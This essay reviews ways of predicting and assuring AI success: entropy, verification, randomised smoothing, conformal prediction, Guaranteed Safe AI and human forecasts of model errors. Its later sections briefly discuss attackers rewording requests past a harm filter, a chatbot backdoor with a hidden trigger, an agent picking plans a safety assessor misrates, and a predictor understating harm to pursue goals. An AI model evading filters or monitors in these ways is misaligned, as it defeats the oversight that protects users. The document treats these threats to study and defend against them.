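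Yampolskiy's proof does not concern outcomes, and he accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance and that we can typically foresee an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps. His result is compatible with the aims of Zhou and colleagues, who cite his paper when they argue that predicting a system's full behaviour is not always practical. But he concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This does not follow from the proof alone, because people can limit what a system can do without knowing what it will choose to do. For example, a chess program that can only output legal moves can do nothing worse than lose, even if nobody can predict its moves.

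### Counting the bits

Zhou and colleagues say that validity is "arguably" less subject to chance than full behaviour, but don't prove it. A standard result in information theory supports them, on one condition. Information theorists measure uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. For an outcome $V$ with possible values $v$, the entropy is

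$$H(V) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

The condition is that the system's behaviour $B$ and its surroundings $E$ together determine whether the outcome is valid. In that case,

$$H(B,E) = H(V) + H(B,E \mid V) \;\geq\; H(V)$$

The total uncertainty about behaviour and surroundings is the uncertainty about the outcome plus the uncertainty that remains once we know the outcome. This remaining uncertainty cannot be negative, so the outcome can never be more uncertain than the behaviour and surroundings together.

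A system's full behaviour can be far more uncertain than its outcome. Suppose a self-driving car makes 1,000 independent choices on a journey, each between two equally likely options. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible journeys, and the entropy of the car's behaviour is 1,000 bits. If the car has a 95% chance of arriving safely, the entropy of the outcome is only 0.29 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty is about which of the many journeys with the same outcome the car will take.

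Low entropy does not guarantee a good forecast, though. Suppose a passenger counts a journey as successful only if the car makes an even number of left turns. The outcome then has an entropy of one bit, but no forecast made before departure can beat a coin toss. Even someone who knew 999 of the 1,000 choices in advance would have to guess. Safe arrival is easier to predict because many sequences of choices lead to it and the car corrects its course when something goes wrong.

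The condition can also fail. Zhou and colleagues note that when people judge validity, they may give different verdicts on the same sequence of events. For example, a chatbot might always tell the same joke to users who find it funny half of the time, depending on their mood. If we leave mood out of the surroundings, the chatbot's behaviour is certain, but there is one bit of uncertainty about its success.

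### When errors are harder to foresee than behaviour

The program that sends every complaint to department 4 is a less artificial example. Its behaviour has zero entropy, but for someone who has not read the next complaint, whether the program will route it correctly has an entropy of 0.61 bits. Outcomes are therefore not always easier to predict than behaviour alone. This is consistent with the inequality, because the correct department belongs to the surroundings and has an entropy of 2.12 bits.

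Zhou and colleagues use this program to warn against treating simple models as the way to predictable AI. If a simple model hasn't learned something about its task, a predictor has to learn it to anticipate the model's mistakes.

The same problem arises whenever an answer is easy to guess but hard to check. A patient may be sure that a chatbot will recommend the standard treatment for an illness, but not know whether that treatment will work. Knowing the recommendation in advance is of little use here, because the patient's uncertainty is about medicine, not the chatbot.

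### Does undecidability favour predicting outcomes?

Entropy doesn't measure the effort of calculation. If we know a program's code and input, and the program makes no random choices, both its behaviour and its success have an entropy of zero, even if working them out would take a thousand years. In some cases no general method for working them out exists. Yampolskiy appeals to Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not of how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

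The same proof applies to outcomes and behaviour, because "routes every complaint correctly" and "sends some complaint to department 4" are both non-trivial properties. The proof is therefore not a reason to predict outcomes instead of behaviour.

Suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it routes every complaint correctly. If a correct router is possible, then for any program P we can write a router that runs P and, once P stops, sends the complaint to the right department. This router is correct if P stops, and never gives an answer if P runs forever. The checker could therefore determine whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P. The same argument applies to predicting behaviour. If we change the router so that it always picks department 4 after running P, it sends some complaint to department 4 if and only if P stops, so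 no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever send a complaint to department 4.

Zhou and colleagues don't appeal to undecidability, and their case is better without it. Undecidability means that no single method can always give the right answer about every program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs or use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

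Time limits make both behaviour and outcomes easier to determine. If we run a router for a minute, we can see whether it sends a given complaint to department 4 in that time and, if we know the correct department, whether it chooses correctly. A typical language model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so it always stops if its answers have a maximum length. In principle, someone could test such a model on every input up to a certain length, but there are far too many to test in practice.

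Prediction is also easier if we settle for probabilities. After testing a router on 1,000 randomly chosen complaints, we can estimate the share that it sends to department 4 to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. We can estimate the share that it routes correctly just as precisely, if someone has worked out the right answers. Neither estimate covers every possible complaint, and both can be badly wrong if next year's complaints are different.

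### When surprise is the point

Even if people could predict everything an AI system will do, they would not always want to. Someone who could foresee each sentence of a report would have little reason to ask a language model to write it. Zhou and colleagues observe that people use AI partly for its original and unpredictable outputs, for example when making a wedding invitation or a magazine illustration. They also want to leave a self-driving car free to decide how to reach its destination.

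People usually want some kinds of surprise and not others. A couple may be delighted by an unexpected turn of phrase in their wedding invitation, but they want the date to be right. A predictor of validity could estimate the chance of a wrong date without knowing anything about the wording.

Creative success is harder to predict. An art editor may ask for a cheerful picture of a harbour, receive a gloomy one, and realise that it suits the article better. The picture changed what the editor wanted, so no description of success written beforehand would have covered it. In such work, predictors are likely to be better at anticipating definite faults, such as an offensive image, than what people will love.

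### When people need to know the actions

A pedestrian at a crossing needs to know, within a second or two, whether the approaching car is about to stop. The pedestrian doesn't need a forecast of everything the car will do, and a prediction that it will probably reach its destination safely doesn't help. Being predictable to others is also part of what makes the car safe for its passengers, because people may step in front of it or run into it if it brakes and turns in ways they don't expect.

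Roboticists, among them Anca Dragan, distinguish between predictable motion, which matches what observers expect if they already know the robot's goal, and legible motion, which lets observers work out the goal quickly. The two can conflict. If two cups stand next to each other, the most predictable way to reach for the left one is in a straight line. But a movement that first swings out to the left shows sooner which cup the robot will take, so a person working beside it can safely reach for the other.

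Auditors care about how an agent reached its result. Rabanser and colleagues point out that when an AI agent takes different steps each time, it is harder to check that it complies with rules, and it may also fail in different ways. They measure this variation by running the same task repeatedly and comparing the actions. Suppose an agent handles a refund by looking up the order, checking the customer's identity, paying the customer and recording the payment. On the next run, it pays before checking the identity. Both customers were entitled to their refunds, so the outcomes are equally good. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs, and it gives a perfect score of 1 because the agent took the same four actions. Another compares the order of the actions and gives 0.5, because turning one sequence into the other means changing two of its four steps. An auditor would want to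 know about the change in order, because paying before checking will eventually send money to the wrong person.

The value of such consistency depends on the job. Rabanser and colleagues think it matters a great deal where people must be able to audit or reproduce a process, but that users may want to leave it out of the score for open-ended creative work. They also report that the US aviation authority requires flight-critical software to run deterministically.

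For auditors, we can often turn the problem back into one of predicting validity by counting a refund as invalid if the agent pays before checking. A predictor can then estimate how likely the agent is to break that rule, without forecasting anything else it does. This works less well for people who have to plan around a decision. Suppose an AI system decides on building permit applications. Knowing that the system follows the law in 98% of cases would help an applicant somewhat. But before buying the land, the applicant needs to know whether the system will allow a third storey, which requires predicting the decision itself. Human officials have to apply published rules partly so that people can make such predictions for themselves.

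## How does predicting success differ from verifying a system or guaranteeing its robustness?

Predicting a safe journey means giving it a probability, and the car may still crash. Verification goes further by trying to prove that a system meets a written specification on every input. Researchers can also look for guarantees that cover small changes to an input, or the average over many uses. Zhou and colleagues ask only where a system works and don't require a guarantee that it always does.

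### Proofs about programs

Formal verification starts from a specification, a mathematical statement of what a program must do. A person or an AI system writes a proof that the program does it, and a proof checker such as Lean checks every step. For example, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original. Testing could not establish this, because there are too many possible files to try.

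The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks it. In about 106 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads an archive's header, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file whose listed contents came to several exabytes made the program run out of memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the software underneath every Lean program, which the proofs assume is correct.

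When a verified program fails, the cause is usually outside the proof, such as an unverified part, a false assumption or a specification that leaves out something people wanted. Occasionally the proof checker is at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours of the report and the rest within five days. Even before the fix, listing the proof's assumptions in Lean would have revealed an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiler.

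### What cheaper proofs change

Verified software has been rare mainly because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). In that study, Claude Code, an ordinary AI coding tool, was given whole lemmas (intermediate theorems) to prove and did better than systems built for the purpose. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that AI suits this work because proofs are hard to find but easy to check, so an unreliable AI can write them as long as a reliable checker rejects its mistakes. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports an automated workflow that produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real codebases with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

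A proof checker cannot establish whether a specification describes the right behaviour. Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, gives an example in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). An AI system rewrites a library that encrypts internet traffic. The new code passes every test, but the time one step takes depends on the secret key, so an eavesdropper could learn about the key by timing that step. A proof can rule this out if the specification forbids such differences in timing. If the specification only describes the output, the proof can succeed despite the leak. People may also miss such gaps, since even experts may overlook subtle errors, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out.

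Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, measured how much the specification matters. They built formal specifications and proofs for 500 real software issues and tested the model Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of its fixes that passed every hidden test still went wrong on some other input. When the model received a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. (The paper also gives audit failure rates of 51% for resolved issues and 92% for unresolved ones. Those would put the overall pass rate below half, so the figures must rest on different counts.)

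Most of the faulty specifications covered only part of what people wanted. One of the 500 issues concerns a plotting program that cuts off the edge of a histogram. The correct specification requires the frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second condition, a frame far larger than the data would pass. Even when the specification is right, the proofs concern a version of the code in a language made for verification, while the real software is in Python. Ma and colleagues had to compare the two versions by running them on at least 100,000 generated inputs, so any guarantee about the Python code depends partly on tests.

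Proofs that take little effort help most when an AI system's output is itself a program or a proof, because a user can then have the answer checked instead of estimating the chance that it is right. They don't help with a marketing speech, because nobody can write a full specification for one.

### Small changes to an image

A large neural network is much harder to verify than the software it writes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a network with a few billion parameters is far too big for today's verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also objects to proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, because such proofs may not hold for the network that actually runs.

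Some guarantees are narrower but easier to obtain. A classifier is certifiably robust on an image if its label provably stays the same under every change up to a certain size. One method, randomised smoothing, works without access to the network's internals. The software makes, say, 100,000 copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and chooses the label that the network gives most often. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts too, but it still mostly overlaps with the original distribution, so the share of copies given each label cannot change much.

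Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out in 2019 how far this guarantee reaches. If the winning label gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, where $p$ is more than half, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, no change smaller than $R$ can alter the label:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 99% becomes 2.33. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 to 1. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 99\%$, $R$ is about 1.16. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, so the change has a size of 1.73 and is outside the guarantee. Fog alters nearly every pixel, so it is usually much further outside.

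Because the software estimates $p$ from a sample, there is a small chance, often set at 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong. If the label changes within the limit, either the sample was misleading or there is a bug. The certificate also shows only that the label is stable, not that it is right. If the network labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in 99% of the noisy copies, the software will certify the wrong label.

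### A thousand journeys without a failure

Testing can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate without any knowledge of how the system works. Suppose a car completes 1,000 test journeys without a failure. If the journeys are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the average failure rate is below about 0.3%.

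Now suppose that 2% of journeys are on foggy mountain roads, where the car fails 15% of the time, and that it never fails anywhere else. Its average failure rate is 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.3%, and about one such car in 20 would pass the test. The 1,000 journeys would include only about 20 on foggy mountain roads. If all 20 succeeded, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the car fails there less than about 14% of the time. To lower that limit to 0.3%, they would need about 1,000 successful journeys on foggy mountain roads. They could get these from about 50,000 journeys chosen at random, or by deliberately testing on those roads in fog.

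A forecaster who knows where the car fails would assign a 15% risk to the foggy mountain journeys and none to the others. Owners who leave the car at home for those 2% of journeys would avoid every failure. The average failure rate also depends on where the car is driven. If someone who lives in the mountains makes 20% of their journeys in these conditions, the same car would fail on 3% of their journeys, ten times the tested rate.

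Reliability engineers deal with this by stating how people will use the system. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, for a stated mix of tasks. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the car has a 74% chance of completing its next 100 journeys without failure. If its next ten journeys are all on foggy mountain roads, its chance of completing them without failure is only 20%. This calculation assumes that tasks are independent, which is reasonable for a chatbot that starts each task in a new session, but not for an agent that carries its memory and mistakes from one task to the next. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add that the evidence is no longer valid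 once the model, its tools or its sources of information change.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a car that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. That is somewhat generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without failing. The 95% upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles. They also note that the conclusion can become false even if the car doesn't change, for instance if human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

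### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a program that sends complaints to five departments gives each department a probability, and we want sets that contain the correct department 90% of the time. We take 999 old complaints whose correct departments we know, and for each one we record the probability the program gave the correct department. We rank these probabilities from high to low and look up the 900th, which might be 15%. For each new complaint, the set includes every department to which the program gives at least 15%.

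If the new complaint comes from the same source as the old ones, the probability the program gives its correct department is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 900. This holds however bad the program is, but a bad program will produce larger sets, which are less useful. A complaint whose set has one department can be sent straight there, while a person should probably read a complaint whose set has four.

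The 90% is an average, like the failure rate of the car. The rate might be 95% for ordinary complaints and 45% for the difficult tenth. We can fix this by ranking difficult complaints separately, but only if we know which ones they are. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual complaint and still give useful sets. One wrong set is no evidence of a fault, since we expect about one in ten to be wrong. If 20% were wrong over several months, that would probably mean the new complaints differ from the old ones.

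### A forecast for one journey

An assessor makes a more specific claim than any of these methods, but it relies only on records of past journeys, and nothing guarantees that its estimate is right. One crash after a forecast of 85% success is very weak evidence that the assessor is unreliable, but if the car crashes on half of all journeys with that forecast, the assessor is badly calibrated.

Zhou and colleagues consider using a system only when an assessor's predicted chance of success is above a threshold, such as 95%. If the assessor is well calibrated, this rule guarantees that, on average, at least 95% of the accepted journeys will succeed. The paper's formal definition of an operating range also limits the average prediction error, so a high success rate reached by luck is not enough.

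### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think safety-critical AI needs stronger assurance than tests can provide. They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months on it. Their alternative, Guaranteed Safe AI, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system stays within the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

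For a self-driving car, the specification could be a ranked set of rules about collisions and lawful driving. The world model would cover the car's components, the weather and other road users. While the car drives, monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If any assumption fails, a backup system would take over and follow a smaller set of core safety rules.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error probability of one in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is about 90% after 1,000 steps.

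Zhou and colleagues object that this approach has to model both how the AI system behaves and how the world responds. These are the two harder things to predict, and an assessor can skip both. The objection is only half right, because a verifier can check a route after the AI system proposes it, without having to predict the proposal. Modelling the world is harder to avoid, but the model can be cautious instead of precise.

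Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 2.2 seconds and 12 metres to stop. The model allows each pedestrian to run in any direction at up to 5 metres per second, instead of predicting what they will do. In 2.2 seconds they can cover 11 metres, so if nobody is within 11 metres of the car's stopping path, the car cannot hit anyone before it stops. This model is a sound overapproximation, because it includes everything that can happen along with many things that won't. However, the car would have to crawl down a busy street to meet this condition. The proof also depends on the brakes and sensors, so ice or fog could invalidate it unless the model allows for them.

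### Can anyone verify the physical world?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, but their proofs ruled out only bugs in the code, not a broken transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four-fifths of it.

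Dickson expects the most serious threats from AI to be even harder to model, because they involve people. To prove that a new virus is harmless, scientists might have to simulate a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of a very simple cell's life. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof about a machine applies to the physical machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

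*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, argues that a world model's claims have to be true but don't have to be exact. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to rule out infection. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is much easier than simulating a body, but it doesn't cover all of Dickson's concerns, which include DNA that someone inserts into cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

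Dickson believes supporters of the approach are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that they are not, because the specification can include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues do accept limits on the probability of failure as well as outright proofs. The essay suggests using cryptographic authentication to connect a proof with a particular machine, but admits that people would also need to know nobody has tampered with the hardware.

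Dickson expects any guarantees to cover only short periods. The essay responds that such guarantees may be enough if a simple, trusted controller is ready to take over. The advanced AI system stays in charge only while the trusted controller could still restore safety, so the verifier only has to check a few steps ahead.

In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The essay offers no method, and concedes that the approach suits chatbots poorly, because language is too open-ended, and is more promising in well-understood areas such as power grids. The objections in another comment are that useful sound approximations are unrealistic and that monitors would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. The second objection is unfair, since the guarantee depends on assumptions and the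 monitors check whether those assumptions still hold.

### What a prediction cannot promise

Supporters of verification can fairly say that predictions are weakest where people most need assurance. Suppose an assessor assigns zero risk to an action that causes a disaster, and makes this mistake once in a million uses. The mistake adds only one millionth to its Brier score. Zhou and colleagues suggest finding the worst case by searching for the instance with the lowest predicted validity, but that instance may not be the actual worst case. If a self-driving car's assessor was trained without examples of fog, the search may return an icy bend and miss the foggy road where the car is most likely to crash.

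An assessor also relies on the future resembling its records. In an experiment that Zhou and colleagues describe, average calibration error doubled from 0.011 to 0.022 when an assessor moved to unfamiliar kinds of tasks. The error was still small, but the tasks came from existing benchmarks, and the real world can change more than that. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that it will, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. The theorem about lean-zip doesn't depend on the future resembling the past, because it covers every file below a gigabyte, whoever made it.

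Adversaries make the problem worse. Suppose a filter predicts whether a chatbot's answer will be harmful, and misses one harmful request in 1,000. If its mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Someone with a copy of the filter could look for its mistakes in private. A developer could also hide a backdoor in the chatbot that is extremely hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Records of ordinary use would never contain the trigger, so an assessor trained on them would still predict success when the trigger appeared.

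The AI system can act as an adversary even if nobody intends it. If an agent generates thousands of plans and picks the most profitable one that the assessor rates as safe, it will tend to pick plans that the assessor has rated wrongly. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem for specifications, where a simple measure of harm may work well in normal situations but fail when a system optimises against it. Verification has the same problem, but only in the specification and the world model, which people can inspect, whereas the causes of an assessor's errors are usually hidden in its training data.

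### Guarantees about predictors

A predictor can have its own guarantees. Suppose the car's owners decide to travel only when the assessor gives at least a 99% chance of success. They test this rule on journeys not used to train the assessor. If it accepts 1,000 of them and none fails, the owners can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of accepted journeys will fail. If they try ten thresholds and keep the one that looks best, its result may be partly luck. Requiring 99.5% confidence for each threshold is enough to correct for this, and raises the limit to about 0.53%.

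This limit has the same form as the one for the untreated car, and also holds only on average and while conditions stay the same. But the rule has already removed the journeys that the assessor recognises as dangerous, so fewer dangerous journeys are averaged in with the safe ones. Randomised smoothing could add some protection against attackers by certifying that small changes to an image cannot turn a rejection into an acceptance. Smoothing is harder to apply to text, because rewording a request is not a small numerical change.

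Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different worry, that a very capable predictor might develop goals and understate harm to achieve them. They propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for what happens after people act on its predictions. The data separate facts from claims, so a newspaper statement is recorded as "someone claimed this". The predictor then serves as a guardrail for other AI systems, or for its own answers.

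The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. If the risk is one in 10,000 without the action and one in 1,000 with it, the action raises the odds about tenfold. When the increase exceeds a set limit, the system withholds its answer or falls back on something safer.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. To cause the kind of harm they consider, a predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and that training does not favour them. The result does not cover errors caused by missing data or limited computing power, or misuse by people. The proof also relies on a step that separates facts from claims, and the paper sets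 requirements for this step but gives no finished algorithm.

### The forms of assurance compared

| Assurance | What it promises | Inputs covered | Main assumptions | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | The program meets its specification | All that the specification covers | The checker, runtime and hardware work | An assumption was false, or the specification left something out |
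| Randomised smoothing | The label stays the same | All small enough changes to one input | Correct code and no rare sampling error | If the label changes within the limit, an assumption was false |
| Failure-free testing | The average failure rate is below a limit, with stated confidence | Future uses, on average | Tests are independent and typical of real use | Little from one failure; many suggest that conditions differ or the test was lucky |
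| Conformal prediction | Sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate | Future instances, on average | Old and new instances come from the same source | Nothing from one miss; too many suggest that the source has changed |
| Assessor's forecast | An estimated chance of success, with no guarantee | One instance | Past records are relevant to this instance | Little from one failure; many after confident forecasts show poor calibration |
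| Guaranteed Safe AI | The safety specification holds, or fails with limited probability | All situations in the world model | The world model covers what can really happen | The model or specification was wrong, or an allowed rare failure occurred |

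## How well do people, and the systems themselves, foresee failures?

The person about to use an AI system is often the only one in a position to predict whether it will fail. A student has to decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer, and a manager has to decide which jobs to give an agent. Both usually have little to judge by except how hard the task looks.

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and others compared people's judgements of how difficult questions were with the mistakes that language models made on them. The models made more mistakes on questions that people found more difficult, but they also failed on some easy ones, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could stop checking. When people did check, they often accepted wrong answers. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, Zhou and colleagues conclude that human difficulty is a good predictor of errors,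 but that people make poor use of it when they decide which answers to reject.

### Judging a chatbot like a person

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest a reason. We assume that a person who fails an easy sum will probably fail harder ones, and that a person who solves a hard problem can solve easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people make the same assumptions about AI, where they can be badly wrong.

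The study used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. It measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong in a paid online test. People solved 67% of the problems on average, and ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82%. But ChatGPT did worse than people on the problems that people found easy, and its success had no detectable connection with how difficult people found the problems.

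New participants then estimated the chance that ChatGPT (911 participants) or a randomly chosen person (222 participants) would answer a problem correctly. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The adjustment for ChatGPT was smaller, but it should have been close to zero. Participants next learned how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem and could revise their estimate. Their expectations fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

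Zhou and colleagues put the participants' average Brier score at about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% every time, and compare it with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor. Someone with no insight into individual problems could reach 0.15 by always forecasting ChatGPT's average of 82%, which would score 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. If the participants' estimates were unrelated to ChatGPT's actual failures, a score of 0.25 means the estimates were typically about 32 percentage points away from 82%.

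Zhou and colleagues attribute this to people assuming that problems that are hard for humans are also hard for AI, but that assumption probably explains only a small part of it. The average estimate for ChatGPT would differ by only about 32 points (16 either side of the middle) between a problem that everyone solves and one that everyone fails, and few problems are so extreme. Participants presumably also underrated ChatGPT in general, or disagreed widely with one another.

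### Handing over all of the work

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects these beliefs. They gave 117 people a series of 60 maths problems. For each problem, participants chose either a person or an AI system to answer it, then saw whether the answer was right. Half of the problems were easy for people and half were hard. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each. At the end, participants decided who should do ten more problems of each type.

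In one experiment, the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to an AI system. But someone who sees the system beat people on hard problems may conclude that it must also be better at the easy ones. When the system had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants gave it all the problems. When the experimenters presented it as a neutral "black box", 15% did, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55% to 73%.

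Zhou and colleagues summarise the result by saying that people hand the AI every task or none. This is too strong, since more than half of the participants found the best plan even with the humanlike version. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the success rates to make the mistake as likely as possible, so 34% is not an estimate of how often it happens in everyday life. The mistake also didn't lose many correct answers. Over the last 20 problems, the best plan would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI system and 10.1 for giving everything to people.

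Odd mistakes can also put people off a system that works well. Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents, usually answers helpfully but sometimes misunderstands the question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is as useless as advice on baby food, but the mistake is more understandable. Dreyfuss and Raux showed each of about 900 parents and expectant parents either understandable errors or strange ones, all of which Dewey had really made. Of those who saw understandable errors, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw strange ones. Trust also fell less in the first group. Few people went on to use Dewey, about 15 in the first group and six in the second.

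Dewey's good record shows that these parents drew the wrong conclusion about it. Strange errors could still be a warning sign in another chatbot, where they might come with many more ordinary ones.

People project their own choices onto other people as well as AI systems. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what a generative AI system and other people would choose, rather than whether they would succeed. Participants relied on what they would have chosen themselves to a similar degree in both cases, but their average predictions about people were substantially more accurate, probably because people resemble each other more than they resemble an AI system. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimate AI agents relative to themselves, and that they expect an agent's different abilities to be correlated even after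 seeing evidence that they aren't.

### Do people and models find the same things hard?

Projection does little harm when the same tasks are hard for people and for AI systems, which is sometimes the case. Zhou and colleagues report that in HCAST, a set of software and cybersecurity tasks for testing AI agents, the time a human expert needs for a task is a good guide to whether an agent will complete it. The agent's success rate falls smoothly as the tasks get longer. One explanation is that every step carries some risk of failure. If an agent has a 2% chance of failing at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 82% of ten-step tasks but only 13% of hundred-step tasks.

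The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand* describes a study in which Li and colleagues asked more than 20 language models how hard exam questions would be for people. They compared the answers with students' real results in medicine, English, and the reading and maths parts of the SAT, a US college admissions test. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged less than 0.50. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Combining the best 14 models raised the correlation to about 0.66. On the US medical licensing exam, most models easily answered the questions that the most test-takers failed. Telling a model to play a weak student didn't help, as it typically changed the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

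These findings may be compatible, because HCAST includes long tasks with many steps, while exam questions are short. A task that takes an expert hours gives an agent many more chances to go wrong than one that takes minutes. Among short questions, the things that make some harder for people, such as having to remember a rare disease, may make little difference to a model trained on the medical literature.

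Failures on questions that look trivial are the most awkward for users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, collects 544 such questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Each initial question had to be easy for a person without special knowledge, and a leading AI system's failure on it had to seem absurd, so the exam consists of failures that people would not expect.

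The questions come in families of four closely related versions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but earned credit for only 85.8% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. The weakest model earned credit for 18.6%, although it could solve almost every family at least once.

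If errors were independent, a model that answers 96% of questions correctly would get all 16 right in only 52% of families, and a model that answers 98% correctly would do so in 72%. The top five models did so in between 80.5% and 92.4% of families, so their errors must be concentrated in certain families, which makes them easier to predict. A user who sees a model miscount the mugs in one picture has good reason to doubt its count in the next picture, but not to doubt its algebra. The type of question also helps predict errors, since 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text and symbols.

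The exam doesn't measure how often AI systems fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts. That makes the exam harder than a random sample of simple questions. It may also make newer models look better than they are, because all five models were released before the summer of 2026 and the weaknesses of later ones didn't influence the selection. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

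According to Faisal, human raters answered 90.8% of the initial questions correctly on one attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores on the whole exam. That figure does not measure how often a person would get all 16 answers right.

### Asking the system itself

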